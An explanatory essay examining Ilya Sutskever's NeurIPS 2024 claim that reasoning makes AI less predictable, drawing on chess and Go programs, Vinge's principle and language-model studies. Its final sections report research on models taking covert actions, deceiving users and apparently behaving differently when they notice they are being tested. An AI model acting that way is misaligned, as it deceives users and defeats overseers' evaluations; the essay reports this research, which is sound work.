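# Ilya Sutskever's claim that reasoning makes AI systems less predictable

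## What Sutskever said at NeurIPS 2024

In December 2024 the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver that the more an AI system reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes. He spent about a minute on this claim in a short talk that was mostly about other things. The only evidence he offered was the behaviour of chess programs, and he did not explain what he meant by "unpredictable".

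Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 AlexNet paper, which helped set off the boom in neural networks, and co-founded OpenAI, where he was chief scientist until 2024. He then co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $7 billion by August 2026 but had not unveiled a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

NeurIPS is one of the main yearly conferences on machine learning; NeurIPS (2024) reported 16,777 in-person registrations. Its Test of Time award goes to papers from ten years earlier that have shaped the field. Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024) explained in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* that the committee made an exception that year and honoured two papers. One was "Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks", by Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. It describes a network that reads an English sentence,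 compresses it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and writes a French sentence from that list. The network scored 34.8 on a standard translation test, against 33.3 for a system built on older phrase-matching methods. Sutskever collected the award on Friday 13 December and used his talk to review what the paper had got right.

### The ideas behind the talk

A neural network is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another, layer by layer. Training adjusts the connections between the units until the outputs fit a set of examples. Training a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection is called pre-training, and it produces a language model.

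Sutskever credited pre-training with all the progress people were seeing, but said that pre-training would "unquestionably end". Computing power keeps growing, he said, but the supply of text doesn't, because "we have but one internet" (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He listed what people were trying instead: agents, which carry out tasks on their own; synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training; and extra computation when a model answers. His example of the last was OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The policy institute CFG, in *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall*, saw a safety benefit here, since people could read those chains and catch misbehaviour that had previously stayed hidden.

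Sutskever then turned to superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. He said the field was "obviously" headed there and that such systems would differ in kind from today's. He expected them to act as real agents, reason, understand things from limited data, and be aware of themselves. He made the remark about unpredictability in the middle of that list. The remark matters for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, by acceptable means, though he never used the word "alignment" in the talk.

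### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from a claim on a slide Sutskever had shown in 2014, that a large neural network with ten layers can do anything a human being can do in a fraction of a second. He explained the number ten in an essay, *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so if someone solves a problem in 0.1 seconds, the neurons involved have time to fire only about ten times in a row. Ten steps, each with a huge number of neurons working in parallel, must therefore be enough to solve the problem, and a ten-layer network performs ten such steps. In a 2015 interview with David Beyer, he called this an old argument and said he had seen a paper on it from the early 1980s. In Vancouver he also said the number was ten because that was how many layers people knew how to train at the time.

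The fullest record of what came next is a transcript on the Chinese programming site CSDN, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*. With the unspoken parts filled in, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A large network can do what a person does in a fraction of a second.
2. What a person does that quickly is intuition, or gut feeling.
3. So the deep learning of the past decade has mostly copied human intuition, and humans find their own intuition easy to anticipate. That makes it "very predictable".
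4. Reasoning goes beyond intuition.
5. So reasoning is unpredictable, and the best chess programs, which are unpredictable to the best human players, are a way to see it.

The central sentence is "the more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes", which Sutskever said twice in a row. A second transcription, CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, was made from a different upload of the video and has the same words. The two transcriptions differ only in small details just afterwards, such as whether he said "if you've been working" or "if we've been working" on replicating intuition.

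Step 3 of the argument fits poorly with what Sutskever had said moments before, when he called current language models "strangely unreliable" and complained that they get confused. It is odd to call a machine both very predictable and strangely unreliable. He was probably using "predictable" loosely, for systems that try what a person would try, whether or not they succeed. He also said that the future, unpredictable systems "will not get confused", so he didn't mean "unpredictable" in the sense of error-prone.

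The jump from step 4 to step 5 is the bigger problem, because leaving intuition behind doesn't by itself make anyone unpredictable. Ten people guessing 17 times 24 will give ten different numbers, but most will get 408 if they work it out. In this case reasoning makes people easier to predict, at least for an observer who can also do the multiplication.

That leaves the chess programs as nearly the only support for Sutskever's claim. They show that a very strong system can surprise a weaker observer, but not that each increase in reasoning brings more surprise, which "the more it reasons, the more unpredictable" would literally require.

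### What he left out

Sutskever did not define unpredictability or say how to measure it. He told the audience that he was "not saying how" and "not saying when" the abilities on his list would arrive. He mentioned "the kind of issues that come up with systems like this" but left the audience to imagine them. He did not say whether people could control such a system.

Sutskever could have borrowed a sharper definition from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who had been writing about unpredictability for years before the Vancouver talk. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines it as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even when they know the objectives. Under this definition, people can still make statistical guesses that beat chance, but there is a limit to how good those guesses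 can get. Yampolskiy's earlier *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) had already used game-playing programs as the illustration, pointing out that the developers of Deep Blue (chess) and AlphaZero (Go) did not know what moves their programs would make on each turn.

Sutskever also used "unpredictable" to describe the future, which could be unpredictable even if every individual AI system behaved predictably. He closed by saying that it is impossible to predict the future, and when someone asked him about rights for AI systems, he declined to commit himself because "things are so incredibly unpredictable". He returned to this theme in an interview with the Open University of Israel, where he called AI "extremely unpredictable and unimaginable", as The Hans India's *Ilya Sutskever Warns of an Unpredictable AI Future* reported. Business Today's *OpenAI Co-founder Ilya Sutskever* covered the same theme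 on 30 June 2025.

In the question session, an audience member asked whether a model that can reason would notice and correct its own hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Sutskever said yes. He thought it highly plausible and wouldn't rule out that early reasoning models were already doing it. He objected only to the questioner's comparison with autocorrect, because the real thing would be "far grander". This answer seems at first to conflict with his claim that reasoning makes AI less predictable. A model that catches its own false statements is more reliable and, in one respect, more predictable, since a user can count on its answers being true.

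The two statements can both be true, but only if "unpredictable" has a narrower meaning than it does in the headline sentence. For example, a student who checks her work may solve a problem in a way her teacher never expected and still get the right answer more often.

Someone else asked whether language models can carry out multi-step reasoning on problems unlike those they trained on. Sutskever wouldn't answer yes or no, and said that the standard for generalisation keeps rising. When systems used phrase tables, a system was said to generalise if it could handle wording that wasn't literally in its data. Now, when a model does well in a mathematics competition, people suspect memorisation because somebody may have discussed similar ideas on a forum. He concluded that the models generalise to some degree, but that people do it much better.

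### How the press and others took it

Much of the public account of this talk comes from a Reuters report published the next day, Dastin's (2024) *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. Outside the quotations, Dastin added his own explanation that reasoning through millions of options could make any outcome non-obvious. He gave the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which baffled experts with its 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* attributes both the explanation and the example to Sutskever.

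The transcript contains neither. Chess is the only game Sutskever used as an example. The attribution matters because "millions of options" describes a mechanism, sifting through a vast number of possibilities, and Sutskever didn't offer one.

Other outlets stayed closer to the talk or focused on a different part of it. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quoted him at length and noted that he left people to imagine the "issues". Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* led with his claim that pre-training will end, the same claim that CFG set out to answer.

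The early reactions on blogs mostly accepted the unpredictability claim without discussion or didn't mention it. *Ilya Sutskever* (2024), a post on the New Savanna blog, mentioned unpredictability in a parenthesis, as a side effect of reasoning. Clark (2024), in *Astounding talk by Sutskever*, reported that people were already calling the talk seminal, and declared that the field had been right to equate an artificial neuron with a human one. Some months later, *An observation on self-play* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, said the talk revealed little about Sutskever's current work. It singled out a slide plotting mammals' brain sizes against their body sizes, on which the close relatives of humans follow a different slope from other mammals.

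The neuron comparison that Clark liked also drew the sharpest criticism, almost a year after the Vancouver talk. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the ten-layer argument "extraordinarily dubious". According to the post, Sutskever assumes that an artificial neuron is computationally equivalent to a biological one and builds an overly simple theory of human thought on that assumption. This is a bit harsh, since in the talk he called the two kinds of neuron "similar or at least not too different" and introduced even that as the "dogma" of deep learning. He had also described the link between networks and brains to Beyer as "a faint analogy". But the critic has a point about the conclusion, because a faint analogy is weak support for a claim as broad as "anything a person can do in a fraction of a second".

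The claim about reasoning doesn't depend on the comparison between artificial and biological neurons, though. Even if the two are nothing alike, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and could pick up people's snap judgements from it. The contrast between copied intuition and reasoning would still hold. The chess example would too, since a program's move can surprise a grandmaster whether or not the program resembles a brain. Refuting the neuron comparison would weaken step 1 of the argument but barely change the strength of steps 4 and 5.

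### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

Sutskever didn't define "unpredictable", so anyone who wants to test his claim has to define it first. The word could mean at least four things, and a system can be unpredictable in one sense but not the others.

A system is *unpredictable in its steps* when an observer cannot say in advance which action it will take next. A customer watching a mechanic open up her car doesn't know which part will come out first, but she expects to drive home. Yampolskiy's definition describes this kind of unpredictability. The chess example also fits, because the best human players can't predict the program's next move but know who will win.

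If a system is *unpredictable in its results*, an observer can't say how things will end up. For example, everyone in the courtroom at a jury trial may know the exact order of proceedings without knowing what the verdict will be.

A system *varies between runs* if it gives different answers when someone sets it the same task again. This has little to do with surprising an expert, since a chess program could play the same move in a given position every time and still puzzle a grandmaster.

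Finally, a system can be *unpredictable in new situations*, when tests in familiar conditions do not show how it will behave in unfamiliar ones, just as a driving test passed in July does not show how the driver will handle an icy road in January. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) traces this problem to inputs that the training data barely covers, for which a system's output can be wildly wrong. It adds that the problem affects "frozen" systems that have stopped learning as well as those that keep adapting. Systems can have this problem without reasoning, so in this sense the deep learning that Sutskever called very predictable was already unpredictable.

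## Why chess and Go programs surprise the best players

Strong players can't foresee what the best chess programs will do, so Sutskever's example is accurate. But it doesn't show that reasoning causes the surprise, because the best programs are also far more skilled than any human, and a program can play at grandmaster level without looking ahead.

### How a program picks a move

No program can examine every possible game of chess or Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each of about 80 turns, so the number of possible games has more than 120 digits. For Go, with about 250 legal moves and 150 turns, the number has about 360 digits. Programs therefore work through only some of the possible continuations and compare where they lead before choosing a move.

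*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo starts with a "policy network" that gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained this network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict a strong human's next move. A second network, the "value network", estimates who will win from a given position. Sutskever was one of the paper's 20 authors, and the design closely matches his contrast between intuition and reasoning, because the policy network copies human intuition and a search does the reasoning.

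The search simulates many continuations. At each turn, it adds a bonus to the average value that earlier simulations found for each move, then follows the move with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the move's first-impression probability and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search tries natural-looking moves first, but their bonus shrinks with each visit, so it eventually tries unlikely moves too. At the end of each simulation, the program scores the final position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the finish from there. When time is up, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

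As an example with invented numbers, suppose the policy network rates three moves, A, B and C, at 70, 25 and 5 per cent. An untried move counts as a 50 per cent chance of winning, and looking ahead gives the three moves 52, 50 and 58 per cent. Each move's bonus, in percentage points, is the policy network's percentage divided by one plus the number of visits to that move. Adding the bonus to the chance of winning gives opening totals of 120, 75 and 55, so the search begins with A. After three visits, A's total has dropped to 69.5, and the search tries B. After 23 visits to A and four to B, both totals are down to about 55, and the search tries C. C turns out to be worth 58, so its total stays above 58 and the search spends every remaining visit on it.

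| Move | First impression | Chance of winning after search | Visits out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 52% | 23 |
| B | 25% | 50% | 4 |
| C | 5% | 58% | 773 |

The program plays C, a move that an onlooker with the same first impression would have given a one-in-twenty chance. If looking ahead had given A the 58 per cent instead, the search would have confirmed the favourite and surprised no one. A real search is messier, because the values shift as it goes deeper.

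DeepMind's later program AlphaZero plays chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It uses a single network to suggest moves and judge positions, and it learned only from games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. This result fits poorly with the explanation Dastin added in his Reuters report, that reasoning through millions of options makes the outcome hard to foresee. AlphaZero was stronger despite examining fewer positions because its network directed the search toward promising moves.

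Those first impressions themselves came from search. During training, DeepMind adjusted AlphaZero's network so that its move probabilities matched the search results more closely. A move that took 800 simulations to find early in training could later be the network's immediate first choice. AlphaZero therefore blurs the distinction between intuition and reasoning on which Sutskever's argument depends.

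### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, which it won, AlphaGo placed a black stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo months earlier, at first thought the move odd and then called it beautiful.

People often repeat that the program gave a human only a one in 10,000 chance of playing this move. The figure comes from DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, who gave it on Google's blog after the match. He said only that it was "based on our data", but it probably came from the policy network, which predicted human moves. If so, move 37 is an extreme version of move C in the table, because the search chose it even though the policy network had rated it very unlikely.

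Hassabis gave the same one in 10,000 odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat, so a human can evidently surprise a stronger program too. Ordinary human play isn't that easy to predict either. On positions it had not trained on, AlphaGo's policy network predicted the human expert's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system. Some of those players were presumably thinking hard, so this isn't a clean measurement of intuition, but 57 per cent is far from the "very predictable" of Sutskever's talk.

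### Vinge's Principle

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. Authors can't work out what a character much smarter than they are would do.

According to Vinge's principle, anyone who could predict every action of a more capable agent in a domain would be as capable as that agent there. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess program that defeated the human world champion in 1997. If one of Deep Blue's programmers could always predict its next move, he could play as well as Deep Blue by choosing the move it would make in his position. Since Deep Blue plays better than he does, there must be some moves he can't predict.

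The argument is sound, but it shows only that a weaker player must fail to predict some of the program's moves, not how many. A program could play the obvious move nineteen times out of twenty and win because of the twentieth.

A commenter on Arbital's page raised a different objection, that with enough paper, a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations by hand and get its exact moves. That's true, and it's why the principle only covers prediction without the aid of a machine. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second. Someone who evaluated one position a minute, without sleeping, would need 55 days to reproduce one second of that search.

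People can predict a strong chess program's results even when they can't predict its steps. As they become more confident that the program is strong, they become less sure of its next move and surer that it will win. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty.

Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator writes down a probability for every legal move. She gives 60 per cent to one, 30 to another, and 10 to a third that looks like a blunder. A second player draws its moves at random from her list. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but her forecast of how the game will end is very different. The random player will pick the apparent blunder one time in ten. Over 40 moves like this, it has a 98.5 per cent chance of doing so at least once, and most apparent blunders are real ones. When Deep Blue plays the same move, the most likely explanation is that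 its search found something good there that she missed.

A spectator can make identical forecasts of every move for Deep Blue and a random player, yet opposite forecasts of who will win, because she can't work out where each move leads. If she could, she would know which of the moves she gave a 10 per cent chance are stronger than they look, and she would give them a higher probability for Deep Blue. Those are the moves with which Deep Blue surprises her, while the random player's surprises can be any move, strong or weak.

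The argument fails for games simple and closed enough that people know the best play. Nobody can play noughts and crosses at a superhuman level, so a perfect program won't surprise a competent adult. The same is true of chess positions with six or fewer pieces, and some with seven. Programmers have worked backwards from every possible ending and stored the best move for each of these positions in a table, so anyone with the table can look up what a perfect player would do.

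People can be confident about the result only if they already know that the program is stronger. Before the Seoul match they didn't know this, so the result was unpredictable, as were the moves. Hassabis wrote that the 4–1 score surprised everyone, including DeepMind.

### Is it the reasoning or the skill?

Vinge's Principle applies to any player that is better than the observer, whether or not it picks its moves by reasoning. Looking at a program that plays well without any search can help separate the effect of skill on predictability from the effect of reasoning.

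DeepMind built a chess program that chooses moves without considering how the opponent might reply. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues describe it in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to reproduce those estimates. To play, the program uses the network to score each legal move once and picks the move with the highest score.

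Ruoss and colleagues' chess program, which plays without search, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a lead of 230 points corresponds to about a 79 per cent chance of winning. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including that humans resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs punish its occasional tactical slips more severely. By the logic of Vinge's Principle, the program was skilled enough to surprise people even without search, because most of the people it beat would have played as well as it did if they could have predicted all its moves.

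However, the network learned from Stockfish, which does search. Generating the network's training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing time, so the reasoning was done before the game.

The AlphaGo paper contains a cleaner case. Silver and colleagues took the policy network that imitated humans and improved it by playing it against earlier versions of itself, strengthening the moves that led to wins. The network used no search in training or in play, but it won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for every move, yet it played at the level of a good amateur, and a professional would have had little trouble with it. This suggests that the amount of reasoning is not what makes a player hard to predict.

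Search still matters a lot because it makes programs stronger. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero's value network scored 1992 without search and 2470 with 400 simulations per move. Search raised the score of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same approach, from 2418 to 2858. Leela without search came close to AlphaZero with it. So chess does support a version of Sutskever's claim: reasoning makes a program harder for weaker players to predict *to the extent that it makes the program better than them*.

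Reasoning can also make play more predictable. When the searchless network was winning easily, several moves would get the same top score, so it switched between plans and sometimes let a won game slip to a draw or even a loss. In one game it chose a forced checkmate in five moves over one in three. An onlooker would have found its moves hard to guess in these positions, but only because it wasn't sticking to a plan. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by adding some search, having Stockfish choose among the top moves.

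Even a network trained to copy Stockfish often fails to predict its moves. A smaller version of the network, with 9 million parameters, picked Stockfish's move in about 63 per cent of test positions. Some of the misses probably don't matter, since a position often has several moves of nearly equal value.

This surprise doesn't require randomness. The searchless network is deterministic, so it always plays the same move in the same position. For games on Lichess, the researchers added a little randomness to the first five moves to stop opponents from winning by repeating a game that had worked before. Without that randomness, an opponent replaying a recorded game could have predicted every move the program made, even though a grandmaster meeting it for the first time could not.

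### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If the surprise comes partly from what a program has learned about the game, people who learn the same things should be surprised less often. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this on four of the world's best players. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

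The researchers searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity, which they called concepts, that distinguished the continuations it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns in human games accounted for them too well. For each surviving concept, they collected chess positions in which AlphaZero's plan depended on it and used these as puzzles.

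Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

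Before the lesson, the four players together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles, or 25 per cent. The puzzles were hard by design, because the researchers drew them from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. Ordinary games contain plenty of moves that any grandmaster would find, so the 25 per cent doesn't measure how often top players agree with an engine in a normal game.

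One puzzle shows the kind of idea the players were missing. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved the same bishop two squares further along the diagonal, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour lured the pawn forward and weakened the shelter around Black's king, though it looked like a waste of time. Several moves later, White could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would have lost with the pawn still on its original square. Any strong player knows how to provoke a weakness or sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues suspect that humans have fixed habits about which ideas belong in which positions, and that AlphaZero combines ideas more freely.

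All four players improved, and the group's score rose from 25 to 47 per cent, though they still missed 27 of the 51 puzzles in the final phase. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study was small and had no comparison group, and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. The lesson may also have just primed the players to look for strange moves, though Schut and colleagues point out that people at this level do that anyway. If the improvement is real, a short course of examples made a superhuman program somewhat easier to predict without changing how it reasons.

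## Whether longer reasoning makes language models less predictable

Experiments on language models don't support a general rule that more reasoning makes them less predictable. When a model happens to reason for unusually long on a question, its answers vary more. When users let it reason more, its answers usually improve and sometimes become slightly more consistent. But some models' answers vary more with reasoning on than off.

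### From chess search to sampled text

A chain of thought resembles a chess program's search in that it can overturn a first impression, and a model more skilled than its reader can reach an answer the reader wouldn't have found. But a chess program compares continuations under fixed rules, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A language model writes its chain of thought one small piece of text at a time, usually drawing each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates. Each piece affects the ones after it, so two runs on the same question can diverge at an early word and end up with different answers. Many requests, such as asking for help with a difficult letter, also have no clear equivalent of winning, so the user can't predict the result the way a chess spectator can expect the stronger program to win.

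To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each step of reasoning has a 1 per cent chance of an error that changes the answer. After 50 steps, 61 per cent of runs would have no such error, and after 200 steps only 13 per cent would. If the model corrected nine in ten of these errors, 82 per cent of runs would have none left uncorrected after 200 steps. Longer reasoning could therefore make a model's answers vary widely or leave them fairly consistent, depending on how well the model corrects its errors.

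### What error-incoherence measures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this directly, in research for a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how far individual answers fall from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance across all the questions divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means all of its error comes from variation between runs.

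The paper uses several versions of this formula, which give similar results. The squared-error version is the easiest to work through. On a question with four options, it represents the correct answer as 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and represents the model's answer the same way. A wrong answer is off by 1 in two places, so its squared error is 2, while a right answer's is 0. The model's error is the average of these values across its answers. Bias² is the squared error of the model's average answer. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong option has an average answer of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. This is off by 0.2 in two places, so bias² is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The model's error is 0.4, so the variance is the remaining 0.32.

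| The model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four options equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 80% of the time, otherwise one wrong option | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.8 |

The model that is usually right gets a higher incoherence score than the one that guesses. For any model that switches between the right option and a single wrong one, error-incoherence equals accuracy, so a model that is right 99 per cent of the time scores 0.99. The variance column is closer to what most people would call unpredictability. In this example, variance equals the chance that two runs give different answers, which is 75 per cent for the guesser and 32 per cent for the better model.

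Error-incoherence can still distinguish between models that are equally accurate. A model that answers each of five questions correctly in 80 per cent of runs is as accurate as one that always gets the same four right and always makes the same mistake on the fifth. But the second model has an error-incoherence of 0, and anyone who has tested it once on these questions knows what it will answer next time.

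### Long answers and large budgets

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected. Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers to one disconnection question in almost every run, but the researchers chose that example because its variance was among the highest.

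Across these tasks, questions that drew longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence. These questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers made a second comparison on GPQA and SWE-bench. They split the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half, measuring the length of software repairs by the number of actions. The longer halves had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

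A reasoning budget is a setting that tells a model how much to reason before it answers. On GPQA, larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This seems to contradict the comparison of longer and shorter answers, but that pattern may arise mostly because models reason longer when they are already struggling. The budget experiment is the better test of Sutskever's claim that more reasoning brings more unpredictability, because the researchers themselves changed how much the models reasoned. The claim mostly fails that test, though the effect is small.

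Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help because they leave more room for backtracking. They looked for signs of this by counting how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning. On GPQA they found no clear link with error-incoherence, and on MMLU errors were more incoherent when the reasoning contained more "Waits".

Averaging several answers had a much clearer effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the model in the table that is right 80 per cent of the time, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.32 to 0.08 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging works for exam questions, but it can't undo an action that an AI agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

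Larger models' errors weren't reliably more consistent. As Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose a little on the hardest ones, where the data were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step method for finding a minimum, and variance made up more of the error in the larger networks. But those networks ran without any randomness, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeating the same task. Some of the variation on GPQA and MMLU also came from changes the researchers made to the worked examples shown before each question, rather than from chance.

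### Two objections

Critics objected to the word "incoherence", which ordinarily suggests muddled reasoning. Under this measure, a broken program that gave the same wrong answer to everything would score a perfect 0, while a superhuman system that made one random error in a million answers would score almost 1. The researchers accepted part of this criticism and revised their public summary to stress that the measure describes what kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

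Comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question avoids part of this problem. The two groups are about equally accurate, so they contain roughly the same amount of error. Because inconsistency accounts for a larger share of the error in the longer answers, those answers do disagree with one another more. This still doesn't show that the reasoning within any one answer is muddled.

The score also gives little support to the study's boldest conclusion, that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. But a system could pursue a harmful goal very effectively and still have a high score, as long as its few errors were random. The researchers acknowledge that they can measure bias only against a well-defined target, which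 makes hidden goals difficult to study this way.

The other objection is that the difficulty of the question, rather than the length of the reasoning, might explain the variation, since hard questions draw longer reasoning and more varied answers from both people and models. Comparing answers to the same question deals with the simple form of this objection, because the difficulty is the same for the shorter and longer halves. But a critic pointed out that on many questions, a short plausible argument might lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them. Longer answers would then vary more no matter which model wrote them, and the experiment can't rule this out. The cause hardly matters to someone trying to guess a model's answer, since unusually long reasoning is a sign that the answer is harder to predict either way.

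### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. One task tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. The researchers collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five irrelevant statements, the accuracy of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fell from 70 per cent for the shortest answers to 30 per cent for the longest. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent.

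R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent on its shortest answers to 30 per cent on its longest, but it did not obviously become less predictable. Guessing that the shortest answers were right and the longest were wrong would be correct 70 per cent of the time in both cases. Opus 4 did become harder to predict, because it went from almost never failing to failing occasionally. These figures don't separate bias from variance, since accuracy alone can't show whether a model's wrong answers were all the same.

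The mistakes do follow patterns, which differ from model to model. Claude models got distracted by irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3 was better at ignoring them, but made mistakes on trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One such question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. Adding irrelevant statements to these questions helped o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

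In another task, Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits. As it reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it other students' real grades largely fixed the problem.

Someone who knows these habits can foresee many of the errors. But the habits would have been hard to guess from standard arithmetic tests, on which the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. The models' method also varied on logic puzzles. In some runs they worked through the clues systematically, while in others they tried every possible arrangement and kept questioning their own deductions.

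### Evidence that reasoning steadies behaviour

Sutskever expected reasoning models to correct their own hallucinations. A week after his talk, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described a way to use reasoning for safety. OpenAI put its written safety rules into a model's prompts and collected the model's reasoning and answers. It then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the results, so that the model learned to recall the rules without being shown them. In a second stage, another model, which was given the rules, scored the answers, and training reinforced the good ones. OpenAI reported that o1, trained this way, was better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones, and that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar cases. If a model reliably reasons from written rules, anyone who has read them can make a decent guess at what it will do,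 even if they can't predict its exact words.

OpenAI later tried the method on a harder problem with the testing organisation Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports how often models took "covert actions", deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. After training on rules against this, the rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. The tests covered more than 180 situations, built by different researchers separately from the training material. On chats that resembled ordinary use, deception fell by much less, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why, but the models may have become better at noticing when they were being tested. When researchers edited remarks about being tested out of the models' reasoning, covert actions became more common.

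Training of this kind can also leave a model's answers inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used reasoning from stronger models to train weaker ones on safety rules, then collected eight answers to each harmful request. For many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer, more than half of the model's answers were safe. The training had made safe answers more likely, but the same request could still get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one another time.

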